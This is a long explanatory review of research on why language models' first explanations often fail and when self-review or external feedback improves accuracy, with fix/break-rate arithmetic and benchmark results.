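# Why AI-generated explanations fail when tested, and when self-review fixes them

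## What it means to test an explanation and to review it

A language model can write an explanation of almost anything, including what a part of a neural network does, why a chatbot behaved oddly, whether a proof holds, or what an experiment shows. Testing an explanation means drawing a prediction from it and comparing that prediction with something outside the text. Reviewing it means rereading it and deciding whether to keep or change it. Researchers have good reason to do both, because a model's first explanation, the one it gives before any test or review, is often wrong even when it reads well.

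In interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, Parkhamchuk and Payne built a system to label features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers treat as one unit, and it "fires" on some pieces of text and not on others. One feature fires on passages that mention video, so someone who looks only at the passages that activate it most will probably label it "video". The system wrote sentences about music videos, which should have made the feature fire if the label were right, but it did not. The feature actually responds to recorded evidence. More passages like the original ones could not have revealed this, because both labels fit all of them.

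### The terms

The label "video" is a one-shot explanation, produced in a single pass with no later experiment or revision. The music-video sentences came from an agent, a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and using the results to choose its next step.

In self-review, a model examines its own output and decides whether to keep or revise it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, divides the process into an initial response, feedback on that response, and refinement. Much depends on the source of the feedback. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only its own text to work from when asked to review its output. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as an experiment's result, a program's output or a proof checker's verdict.

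External feedback can greatly improve drafts. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that translates machine code back into the intermediate language that compilers use. The share of its translations that ran correctly rose from 56.9% in the first drafts to 94.5% after five rounds of revision with feedback from compiling and running the code. Textual similarity to the reference translation barely rose, from 50.9% to 51.4%, so the revisions changed what the code did much more than how it looked.

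A held-out test checks an explanation on cases not used to form it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one model writes a feature's label from one set of articles, and a different model uses the label to predict where the feature fires in a second set. The second set includes random passages where the feature does not fire and harder ones where a similar feature does. A counterfactual test changes the supposed cause and checks whether the effect changes as predicted. For a feature label, that can mean writing two sentences that differ only in the supposed trigger.

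Scoring an explanation usually requires ground truth, meaning a right answer known independently of the system being tested. Where ground truth is missing or expensive, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, but judges also make mistakes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a judge standing in for human readers matched their yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time.

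### Why first explanations fail

The passages that activate a feature most strongly are few and atypical. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the clean pattern at the top. The top passages also can't show that a label is too broad, because the feature fired on all of them and any label broad enough to cover them will fit. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that fired on step-by-step problem solving and looked like a marker of reasoning. It was actually tracking vocabulary, and it fired just as strongly on a description of a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle.

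Even a fair sample usually fits more than one explanation. Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task of 1960 is the classic demonstration. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule they followed by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two", tried 8, 10, 12, were told it fitted, and grew more confident. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

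Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that the kind of example that can refute a guess depends on how the guess is wrong, and *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) applies this logic to language models. If a guess is narrower than the true rule, as "even numbers increasing by two" was, every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, so only an example outside the guess can refute it. If the guess is broader than the rule, an example that fits the guess can refute it, as a music video can for the guess "video". A tester doesn't know beforehand whether a guess is too narrow or too broad, so a careful one tries both kinds of example.

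*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many different circuits in simple trained neural networks that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations for any one circuit, even under strict causal criteria. Explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree arbitrarily on new data, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, and the chance of choosing a spurious one grows with the number of hypotheses considered.

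Good prose does not help readers choose among explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions in a decision task without making their decisions more accurate on average. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models are also more confident in an answer when they write out their reasoning first, especially when the answer is wrong.

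Finally, no one has yet tried to refute a first explanation, and models tend not to try. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of Wason's task. Under the plain instructions, every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that contradicted it. The researchers then borrowed two prompts from human psychology, asking first for a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, and second for two complementary rules at once. Among the six models that write out reasoning before they answer, these prompts raised the average rate of discovering the rule from 42% to 56%. The other five models improved a little with the first prompt (from 19% to 25%) but did worse with the second (13%).

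Bertolazzi and colleagues used word categories in place of numbers and set up the games so that the natural first guess was too narrow. Across twelve models, those that mostly tested examples that fit their guess tended to solve fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78), and the best, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75%. This correlation could just mean that stronger models do everything better. The prompts in *Failing to Falsify* are better evidence that testing itself matters, because they change only the instruction and keep the model the same. But testing can't fully explain success, because Jhaveri and colleagues also found that switching on a model's reasoning mode raised its success without making it test against its guess more often.

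### The arithmetic of revision

Suppose a review follows the first explanation. It can do two things to the score: turn wrong outputs into right ones, and turn right outputs into wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right beforehand. The fix rate *f* is the share of wrong outputs that the review makes right, and the break rate *b* is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong. Accuracy after one review is

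*p*′ = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The same reviewer can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many outputs were right to begin with. Suppose a reviewer fixes 30% of wrong outputs (*f* = 0.30) and breaks 5% of right ones (*b* = 0.05). If 900 of 1,000 outputs are right, it breaks 45 of them and fixes 30 of the 100 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.885. If only 500 are right, it breaks 25 and fixes 150, so accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.625.

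Rearranging the formula shows that a review helps only when *f*/*b* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). At 90% accuracy, the fix rate must be more than nine times the break rate, and at 95%, more than nineteen times. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) both derive this condition. Reitich also shows how much the two rates can vary in practice. On 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich had the model Llama 3.2 solve each problem again after seeing a worked solution by another model, Mistral. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

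We can't work out how often a review corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones from accuracy before and after alone, so a proper evaluation has to track each item. Reitich takes a published case in which GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before reviewing them and 183 after. The review could have spoiled 8 right answers and corrected none, spoiled 17 and corrected all nine wrong ones, or done anything in between.

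What happens if the model reviews again and again? If the rates stay constant, accuracy settles where fixes and breaks cancel, that is where (1 − *p*)*f* = *pb*. Solving for *p* gives the fixed point

*p*\* = *f*/(*f* + *b*)

which is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.857, for the reviewer above. Each round multiplies the distance from this point by 1 − *f* − *b*, here 0.65, and so accuracy approaches it from either side.

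| Reviews so far | Start at 0.90 | Start at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.706 |
| 5 | 0.862 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 0.858 | 0.852 |

After enough rounds of review, accuracy no longer depends on where it started. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this recurrence and checked it on several models. They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over the next several, and the predictions were close to the measured results. When they set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, it converged on the same figure each time. With the prompt "Are you sure?", which makes models abandon right answers, the fixed point was below the starting accuracy and the model got steadily worse. If the review never changes a right answer to a wrong one,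 *b* is zero and the fixed point is 1. A reliable outside check comes close to ensuring this.

Constant rates are an idealisation, however. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama3-8B over a few rounds, but in general the easy errors are fixed first and the remaining ones are harder to fix. The figures in *ATLAS* imply that each of the first five rounds removed about a third of the remaining failures on average, while the sixth and seventh removed about a twentieth each. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) followed agents that retried image tasks, and counted a task as solved once any attempt had succeeded. Solved tasks therefore stayed solved, so a constant fix rate would have moved the success rate towards 100%. Instead, it rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 70% after the second and 75% after the third,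 then levelled off near 79% at the fifth. The second attempt fixed about 21% of the remaining failures, but the fourth and fifth fixed only about 8% each, mostly because the agents were reusing old plans.

The rates also depend on which model made the errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek is the stronger model, and more of its mistakes lay in how it set up the problem. Slips are easier to catch on a second look. If that pattern is general, a better model has both a higher *p* and a lower *f* when it reviews its own work, and each makes a net loss more likely. The outcome also depends on what the reviewer is given to read. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included help from another model, it broke 100.

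### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

A review need not change anything. Often its product is a verdict, and then what matters is how much more a reader should believe an explanation that a reviewer has approved. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose an explanation has a 0.60 chance of being right and the reviewer passes 95% of right explanations. Let *w* be the share of wrong ones that it also passes. Then

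P(right, given approval) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × *w*)

If a reviewer passes 20% of wrong explanations, its approval raises the probability that an explanation is correct from 0.60 to about 0.88. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the author and passes 80% of wrong explanations, approval raises it only to about 0.64. A reader who sees only the approvals cannot tell which kind of reviewer gave them.

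Repeating the review makes the problem worse. Someone who collected ten approvals from the second reviewer and treated them as independent would calculate a probability of about 0.89 that the explanation is right. But suppose three quarters of wrong explanations fall in a blind spot, where the reviewer approves them every time, and the reviewer passes a fifth of the rest on each reading, for an overall pass rate of 80%. Suppose also that a right explanation which passes once will pass again. A second approval then raises the probability to about 0.65, and no number of further approvals will raise it to 0.66, because rereading can't catch the errors in the blind spot.

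Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, states this as a theorem. Let *G* be the author's answer, *T* whether it is right, *S* the reviewer's score, and *Z* a variable that marks the kinds of input on which author and reviewer both tend to fail. Assume that once *G* and *Z* are known, the score carries no further information about *T*. Then

I(*T*; *S* | *G*) ≤ I(*T*; *Z* | *G*)

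where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score bears on correctness only by way of the blind spot, so it cannot carry more information than the blind spot does. The same ceiling holds for any number of reviews taken together, provided that they jointly satisfy the assumption.

A second bound is easier to apply. If a reviewer passes at least a share 1 − ε of wrong answers, its approval provides at most log₂(1/(1 − ε)) bits of evidence. This limit is 0.014 bits for a reviewer that passes 99% of wrong answers and 0.32 bits for one that passes 80%. In the example above, approval from the reviewer that passes 80% provides 0.25 bits, while approval from the one that passes only 20% provides about 2.25.

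The theorem depends heavily on its assumption. A reviewer normally sees the question as well as the answer and might solve the problem afresh, but the assumption rules out any benefit from doing so. Brilliant acknowledges this. He adds that one can always construct some *Z* after the fact that makes the assumption true, and that the ceiling might turn out to be high. So the theorem does not show that self-review is weak in any actual system. Brilliant cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, as evidence that models share mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That makes a high *w* plausible, but producing a wrong answer is different from approving one, so the 60% can't go directly into Bayes' rule.

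One way to review an answer is to show it to a fresh copy of the same model that has not seen the reasoning behind it. The February version of *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) presented this as a way to reduce correlated error. By April, Brilliant had downgraded it to a rule of thumb that still needs testing, since a fresh copy has the same training and may well have the same blind spots. The verdict of a proof checker or a suite of software tests, by contrast, does not depend on the model's judgment. When the reviewer is a language model, the number to measure is *w*, found by giving it explanations already known to be wrong and counting how many it passes. A high pass rate on right explanations is little evidence that a reviewer can catch errors, since one that approved everything would also have a high pass rate.

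## Asking a model to recheck its reasoning without new evidence

In 2023, two methods raised hopes that language models could improve their own answers. *Self-Refine* uses a single model and three prompts, with no extra training. The first prompt is for an answer, the second is for feedback on it, and the third is for a new version that uses the feedback. The model repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. In one of the paper's examples, a user mentions an interest in table tennis and gets a dull reply. The feedback is that the reply gives no information about table tennis, and the next version is more engaging. In another example, the model rewrites a program to make it more efficient. On a writing task in which the text had to include 20 to 30 given concepts, the method raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%.

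*Reflexion* (2023) describes agents that attempt a task several times. After each attempt, the environment returns a signal, such as success or failure. The model turns this signal into a short written summary and reads it before trying again. The paper reports gains of 22 percentage points on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation; 20% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article; and up to 11% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems.

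A dull reply or a missing concept is visible in the text, so a model can find it by rereading. Reflexion's agents had external feedback. Neither result shows that a model can find a mistake in its own reasoning without such feedback.

### Gains that depended on the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on three benchmarks where earlier papers had reported gains: GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA. They mostly reused the earlier papers' prompts. On the maths problems, for example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered, were told to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answered again based on that review. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 got a more neutral instruction, which said that the answer could be correct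 or incorrect. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 on the full test sets and the other models on samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer (%) | After one review | After two reviews | Reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
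| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

After two reviews, accuracy was below its starting point in all ten rows. Some of the drops amount to one or two questions and mean little on their own, but others are large. GPT-3.5 lost 37.7 points on CommonSenseQA in a single review, so it must have abandoned about half of its right answers or more. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that some wrong options look relevant to the question, and asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

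Two of their GSM8K examples show one successful review and one failed one. In the first, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter twice and calculated a cost of $18, then corrected it to $24 on review. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts are four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated a cost of $75, but when told to find problems, it reported a mistake in a calculation that had none.

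The last column of the table reproduces the procedure behind the earlier gains. The researchers checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as it was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. This makes the break rate in the revision formula zero, which means accuracy can't fall however bad the reviews are.

Accuracy can also rise without any useful reviewing. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If it had then picked at random among the options it had not yet tried, two retries would have fixed half of the errors and raised accuracy to 87.9%. The measured figure was 89.7%, so nearly all of this gain could have come from guessing with an answer key. The stopping rule can't be applied without that key, and anyone who has it has little use for the model's answer.

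None of the three review prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 raised accuracy above that of the first answer, though GPT-4-Turbo came within half a point on GSM8K. This makes it less likely that self-review failed because of a bad prompt.

The prompt for the first answer mattered more than the review. In Self-Refine's writing task, the original first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include every concept, while the feedback prompt had the model identify missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues ran the original prompts on GPT-3.5, the review raised concept coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% in the first draft and fell to 75.1% after the Self-Refine review. The original review had therefore helped mainly by clarifying a requirement that the first prompt left unclear.

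A review also takes extra calls to the model, which might be more useful if spent another way. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0% for the debate, which used nine responses in total. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) found a similar contrast in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. They gave GPT-4 arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning problems, whose solutions a program can check exactly. GPT-4's performance fell sharply when it criticised its own solutions and rose substantially when a sound external verifier checked them. Most of the gain remained when they asked the model again after each rejection without giving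 it detailed criticism, so the verifier's verdict mattered more than the criticism.

Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They concluded that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available, or when developers have trained the model for it on a large scale. They found that prompting alone worked only on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction, such as those where the model can split an answer into parts that are much easier to check than to produce.

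### A more hopeful benchmark

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, was presented at NeurIPS 2025 and covers eleven correction methods, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a plain prompt with no review, averaged over up to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and AQUA and MATH are mathematics datasets.

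| Method | HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no review | +2.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 | +5.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| RCI | −1.1 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +5.9 | −0.2 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +2.3 | −1.4 | +18.9 | +5.8 | +9.9 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +22.1 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +6.7 |
| Reflexion without tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | +0.7 | −18.8 | −12.9 | −10.1 |
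| Reflexion with tools | +7.2 | +2.3 | +8.3 | +3.4 | +7.0 | +6.2 |

RCI prompts the model to find problems with the same instruction that Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, and it still had very little effect on most datasets with newer models. Reflexion's result depended on whether the model had tools such as search. Its prompt tells the model that its previous attempt was unsuccessful, and the model has some way of checking this only if it can look things up.

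Chain-of-Verification and Self-Refine did much better. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to check the facts in its answer, answers them separately, and then revises. This fits the survey's point about splitting an answer into checkable parts. The largest gains were on GPQA, but the baseline there is suspiciously low. The models averaged 18.6% without review, below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's usual four-option questions. Something other than difficulty probably lowered the initial scores, perhaps the answer format or the way the benchmark presented the questions.

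The comparison also mixes the effect of the review with the effect of a different first prompt. Self-Refine's first prompt included nine worked examples and asked for a solution in Python, whereas the baseline prompt only specified the answer format. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning without a review improved results as much as either method did. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in the writing task, and it makes CorrectBench's averages weak evidence that reviewing itself helps.

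Tie and colleagues also measured fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA, AQUA and HotpotQA. With Chain-of-Verification, Claude fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. With RARR, a method that searches the web for evidence, it fixed 47.1% and broke 4.5%. At these rates, a review raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below about 84% for Chain-of-Verification or 91% for RARR. The answers under review seem to have come from several models, so the figures may not describe how well Claude reviews its own work.

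### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues compared tasks that they expected to suit self-review for different reasons. One was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model gets a list of clauses such as "x1 or x15 or not x19" and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. A typical problem has 19 variables and 40 clauses. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only means going through the clauses.

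They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The paper gives fixes and breaks as shares of all questions. The figures below, calculated from those shares, show the fix rate (the percentage of wrong first answers that became right) followed by the break rate (the percentage of right first answers that became wrong).

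| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 / 6 | 15 / 24 | 12 / 35 | 10 / 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 / 0 | 14 / 24 | 20 / 38 | 12 / 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 / <1 | 22 / 7 | 11 / 8 | 17 / 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 / <1 | 24 / 25 | 27 / 23 | 19 / 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 / 0 | 9 / <1 | 25 / 3 | 16 / 27 |

On satisfiability problems, every model fixed at least half of its errors and changed almost none of its correct answers to wrong ones. Mistral's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Claude's from 76% to 94%. This is the clearest case of successful intrinsic self-correction in these studies. It worked because the problem specifies what makes an answer correct, and the model can check this in text. A model can't test most explanations, such as the feature label "video", by rereading them.

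Accuracy on HLE rose after the review for all five models, significantly for two, but the review looks less successful when initially right and wrong answers are considered separately. Claude Haiku got 22 of 200 questions right at first. The review spoiled 17 of those 22 and fixed 22 of the other 178, for a total of 27. Guessing afresh on every question would produce much the same pattern and can raise a score that starts this low, so there is little sign here that Claude Haiku could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

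BBEH falls between these cases. Accuracy rose most on logic puzzles about who lives in which house (16 points on average), puzzles about who is lying (13) and arithmetic with times and dates (13). It fell on recommending films (4 points), spotting sarcasm (3) and questions about sport (3). Stav and colleagues had two language models score each task for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. Both scores correlated with the gain from review (0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning).

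The difference in prompts may also explain part of this. On BBEH, the first prompt called for a short answer in a fixed format, and only the revision prompt explicitly allowed step-by-step reasoning. A model that first answered briefly might well do better with room to reason, even if it found no error in its first answer. This would also explain why tasks that need more reasoning gained more. The correlation with ease of verification is harder to explain this way, although it was weak for Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral. HLE's first prompt did call for step-by-step reasoning, so this explanation doesn't apply to its small gains.

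Results were mixed in word games, where many moves are reasonable and none is simply correct. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's average Wordle score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 out of 1 after review. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others. Claude Haiku scored slightly worse at this after review. It replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, so it was hardly using the review to decide which clues to keep.

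### How the starting point changes the result

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 models with downloadable weights on three benchmarks: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Self-review lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

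| Model | Benchmark | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 20.7 | 1.4 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 35.0 | 5.4 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 35.0 | 19.1 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 48.1 | 4.2 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 40.1 | 3.3 | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 26.5 | 3.4 | +7.3 |

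Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fixed the same share of their errors. The 8B model changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but it had by far the larger gain in accuracy because it started at 17%, compared with 89% for the 70B model, and so had more errors to fix and fewer right answers to lose.

That 17% is surprisingly low, since the same model scored 82% without any review on a sample of GSM8K in CorrectBench. Many other models also have very low first scores on GSM8K in Zhang's data, including Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 22%, against 90% in CorrectBench. The procedures varied from model to model, and one of the documented runs limited answers to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Whatever the cause, a gain of 25 points from such a low start probably reflects recovery from a poor first attempt more than skill at finding mistakes.

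The gains on Corr2Cause have a different weakness. Several models score exactly 84.77%, the score for answering "no" to every question, and no model beat this by more than about half a point, before or after review. The review prompt asked the model to correct its answer if the premises did not justify it, which favours "no". Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56% to 84% may therefore come from answering "no" more often, not from judging the causal claims better.

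Zhang had complete records for two models on GSM8K and recounted every answer. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after review, because the procedure kept the original answer in almost every case. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216. It fixed 27 of its 99 errors (27%) but made 31 of its 1,220 right answers wrong (2.5%).

Zhang tested five wordings of the review instruction on 11 models, using BoolQ questions and holding the first answers fixed. Average accuracy fell with all five, and it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. Stronger encouragement to switch answers led to more additional errors than additional corrections.

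If reviewing every answer does harm, reviewing only the answers that need it might help. Zhang trained a small classifier to select those answers, using signs in the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, though, selective review produced none of the improvement Qwen3-Coder got from reviewing every answer. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that the classifiers were tested on data separate from their training data. The classifiers also have to be trained on questions with known answers, so the information about which answers to distrust comes partly from outside the model.

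### Do weaker models correct themselves better?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, posted in January 2026, claims that weaker models fix a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of its 168 errors (26.8%), and DeepSeek, the stronger model, fixed 5 of its 30 (16.7%). DeepSeek made so few errors that three more fixes would have made the two rates practically equal. The paper's 95% confidence intervals are 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5 and 6% to 35% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's true rate could be the higher one.

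In another part of the same experiment, the order did reverse. Each model first guessed which step of its solution was wrong, then used that guess as a hint to correct the solution. DeepSeek fixed 8 of its 30 errors, or 26.7%, while GPT-3.5 fell to 15.5%. According to the paper's abstract, hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek did better with hints than without them.

The models were also correcting errors on different problems. DeepSeek solved nearly all the problems, so its 30 errors were on unusually hard ones, while GPT-3.5's 168 errors presumably included many on easier problems. Comparing their skill at correction would require giving both models the same wrong solutions. The difference in problems could also explain the paper's strongest evidence, which is that GPT-3.5 fixed 67.9% of its errors with up to three rounds of checking and solving again, while DeepSeek fixed only 20.0%.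 That gap is too large to attribute easily to chance.

The three models in the study, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat, are old, and tests on other models don't show the same pattern. In CorrectBench, GPT-4o improved on all six datasets where it used Self-Refine, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B lost 14 points on HotpotQA and 12 on CommonsenseQA. In the data from Stav and colleagues, Gemini Pro had the highest first-pass accuracy on every benchmark in the table of rates. Its fix rate was the highest on satisfiability, though on only seven errors, and the lowest on BBEH's short-answer questions. But its break rate was the lowest or joint lowest on all four benchmarks. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reviewed only wrong answers, so it couldn't detect this advantage.

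## Errors that models miss in their own text, and corrections they ignore

When a model reviews a wrong answer and leaves it wrong, it may have missed the error, or it may have noticed the error and failed to correct it. Comparing accuracy before and after the review can't show which happened. Two studies from 2025 look at these failures separately. In one, the researcher plants an error and checks whether the model notices it. In the other, the researchers tell the model that its answer is wrong and help it find a better one.

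### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives models questions such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" along with a wrong answer, 3. The wrong answer appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. In the paper's example, when the 3 is in the user's message, the model replies that the answer is 2 and explains how addition works. When the 3 is in its own reply, the model adds nothing and stops. A lack of knowledge can't explain this failure, because the model gave the correct answer in the first case.

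The benchmark has three sets of items. The easiest has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. Another has 1,313 GSM8K problems with worked solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The hardest has 448 problems with real model mistakes, taken from PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions by language models. A model succeeds if its final answer is right.

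If *a*ₒ is a model's success rate when the error is in its own text and *a*ᵤ is its success rate when the same error is in the user's message, then

blind spot = 1 − *a*ₒ/*a*ᵤ

The blind spot is 0 if the model corrects both equally often and 1 if it never corrects its own text. Tsui tested 14 models with downloadable weights, none of them in a reasoning mode, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table shows their average success rates. In the last column, the word "Wait" follows the error in the model's own text.

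| Items | Error in user's message (%) | Error in own text (%) | Own text, then "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own text, while Qwen3-14B corrected one out of 286. Commercial models had the problem too. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected nearly all the trivial errors in a user's message but only 43% of those in its own text, and its average blind spot was 41.4%.

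The two versions differ in who seems to have made the error, but also in what the model has to do next. A model that answers a user has to write a new reply, whereas a model that continues its own text has already given an answer and can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences. Huang and colleagues' review prompts also gave the model a new turn, so the blind spot is better evidence about whether models catch errors as they write than about whether they catch them when asked to check.

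Planted errors may also be easier to correct than a model's real ones. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors as if they came from a user. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. They had been capable of catching the errors they corrected here, but the rest could reflect missing knowledge or another failure to notice. Moving real errors into the user's message therefore helped these models far less than the 64.5% figure might suggest.

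### Why "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" helped less, raising the success rate on the model's own text in GSM8K to about 61% and 60%, respectively. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, as the prompt "Are you sure?" does.

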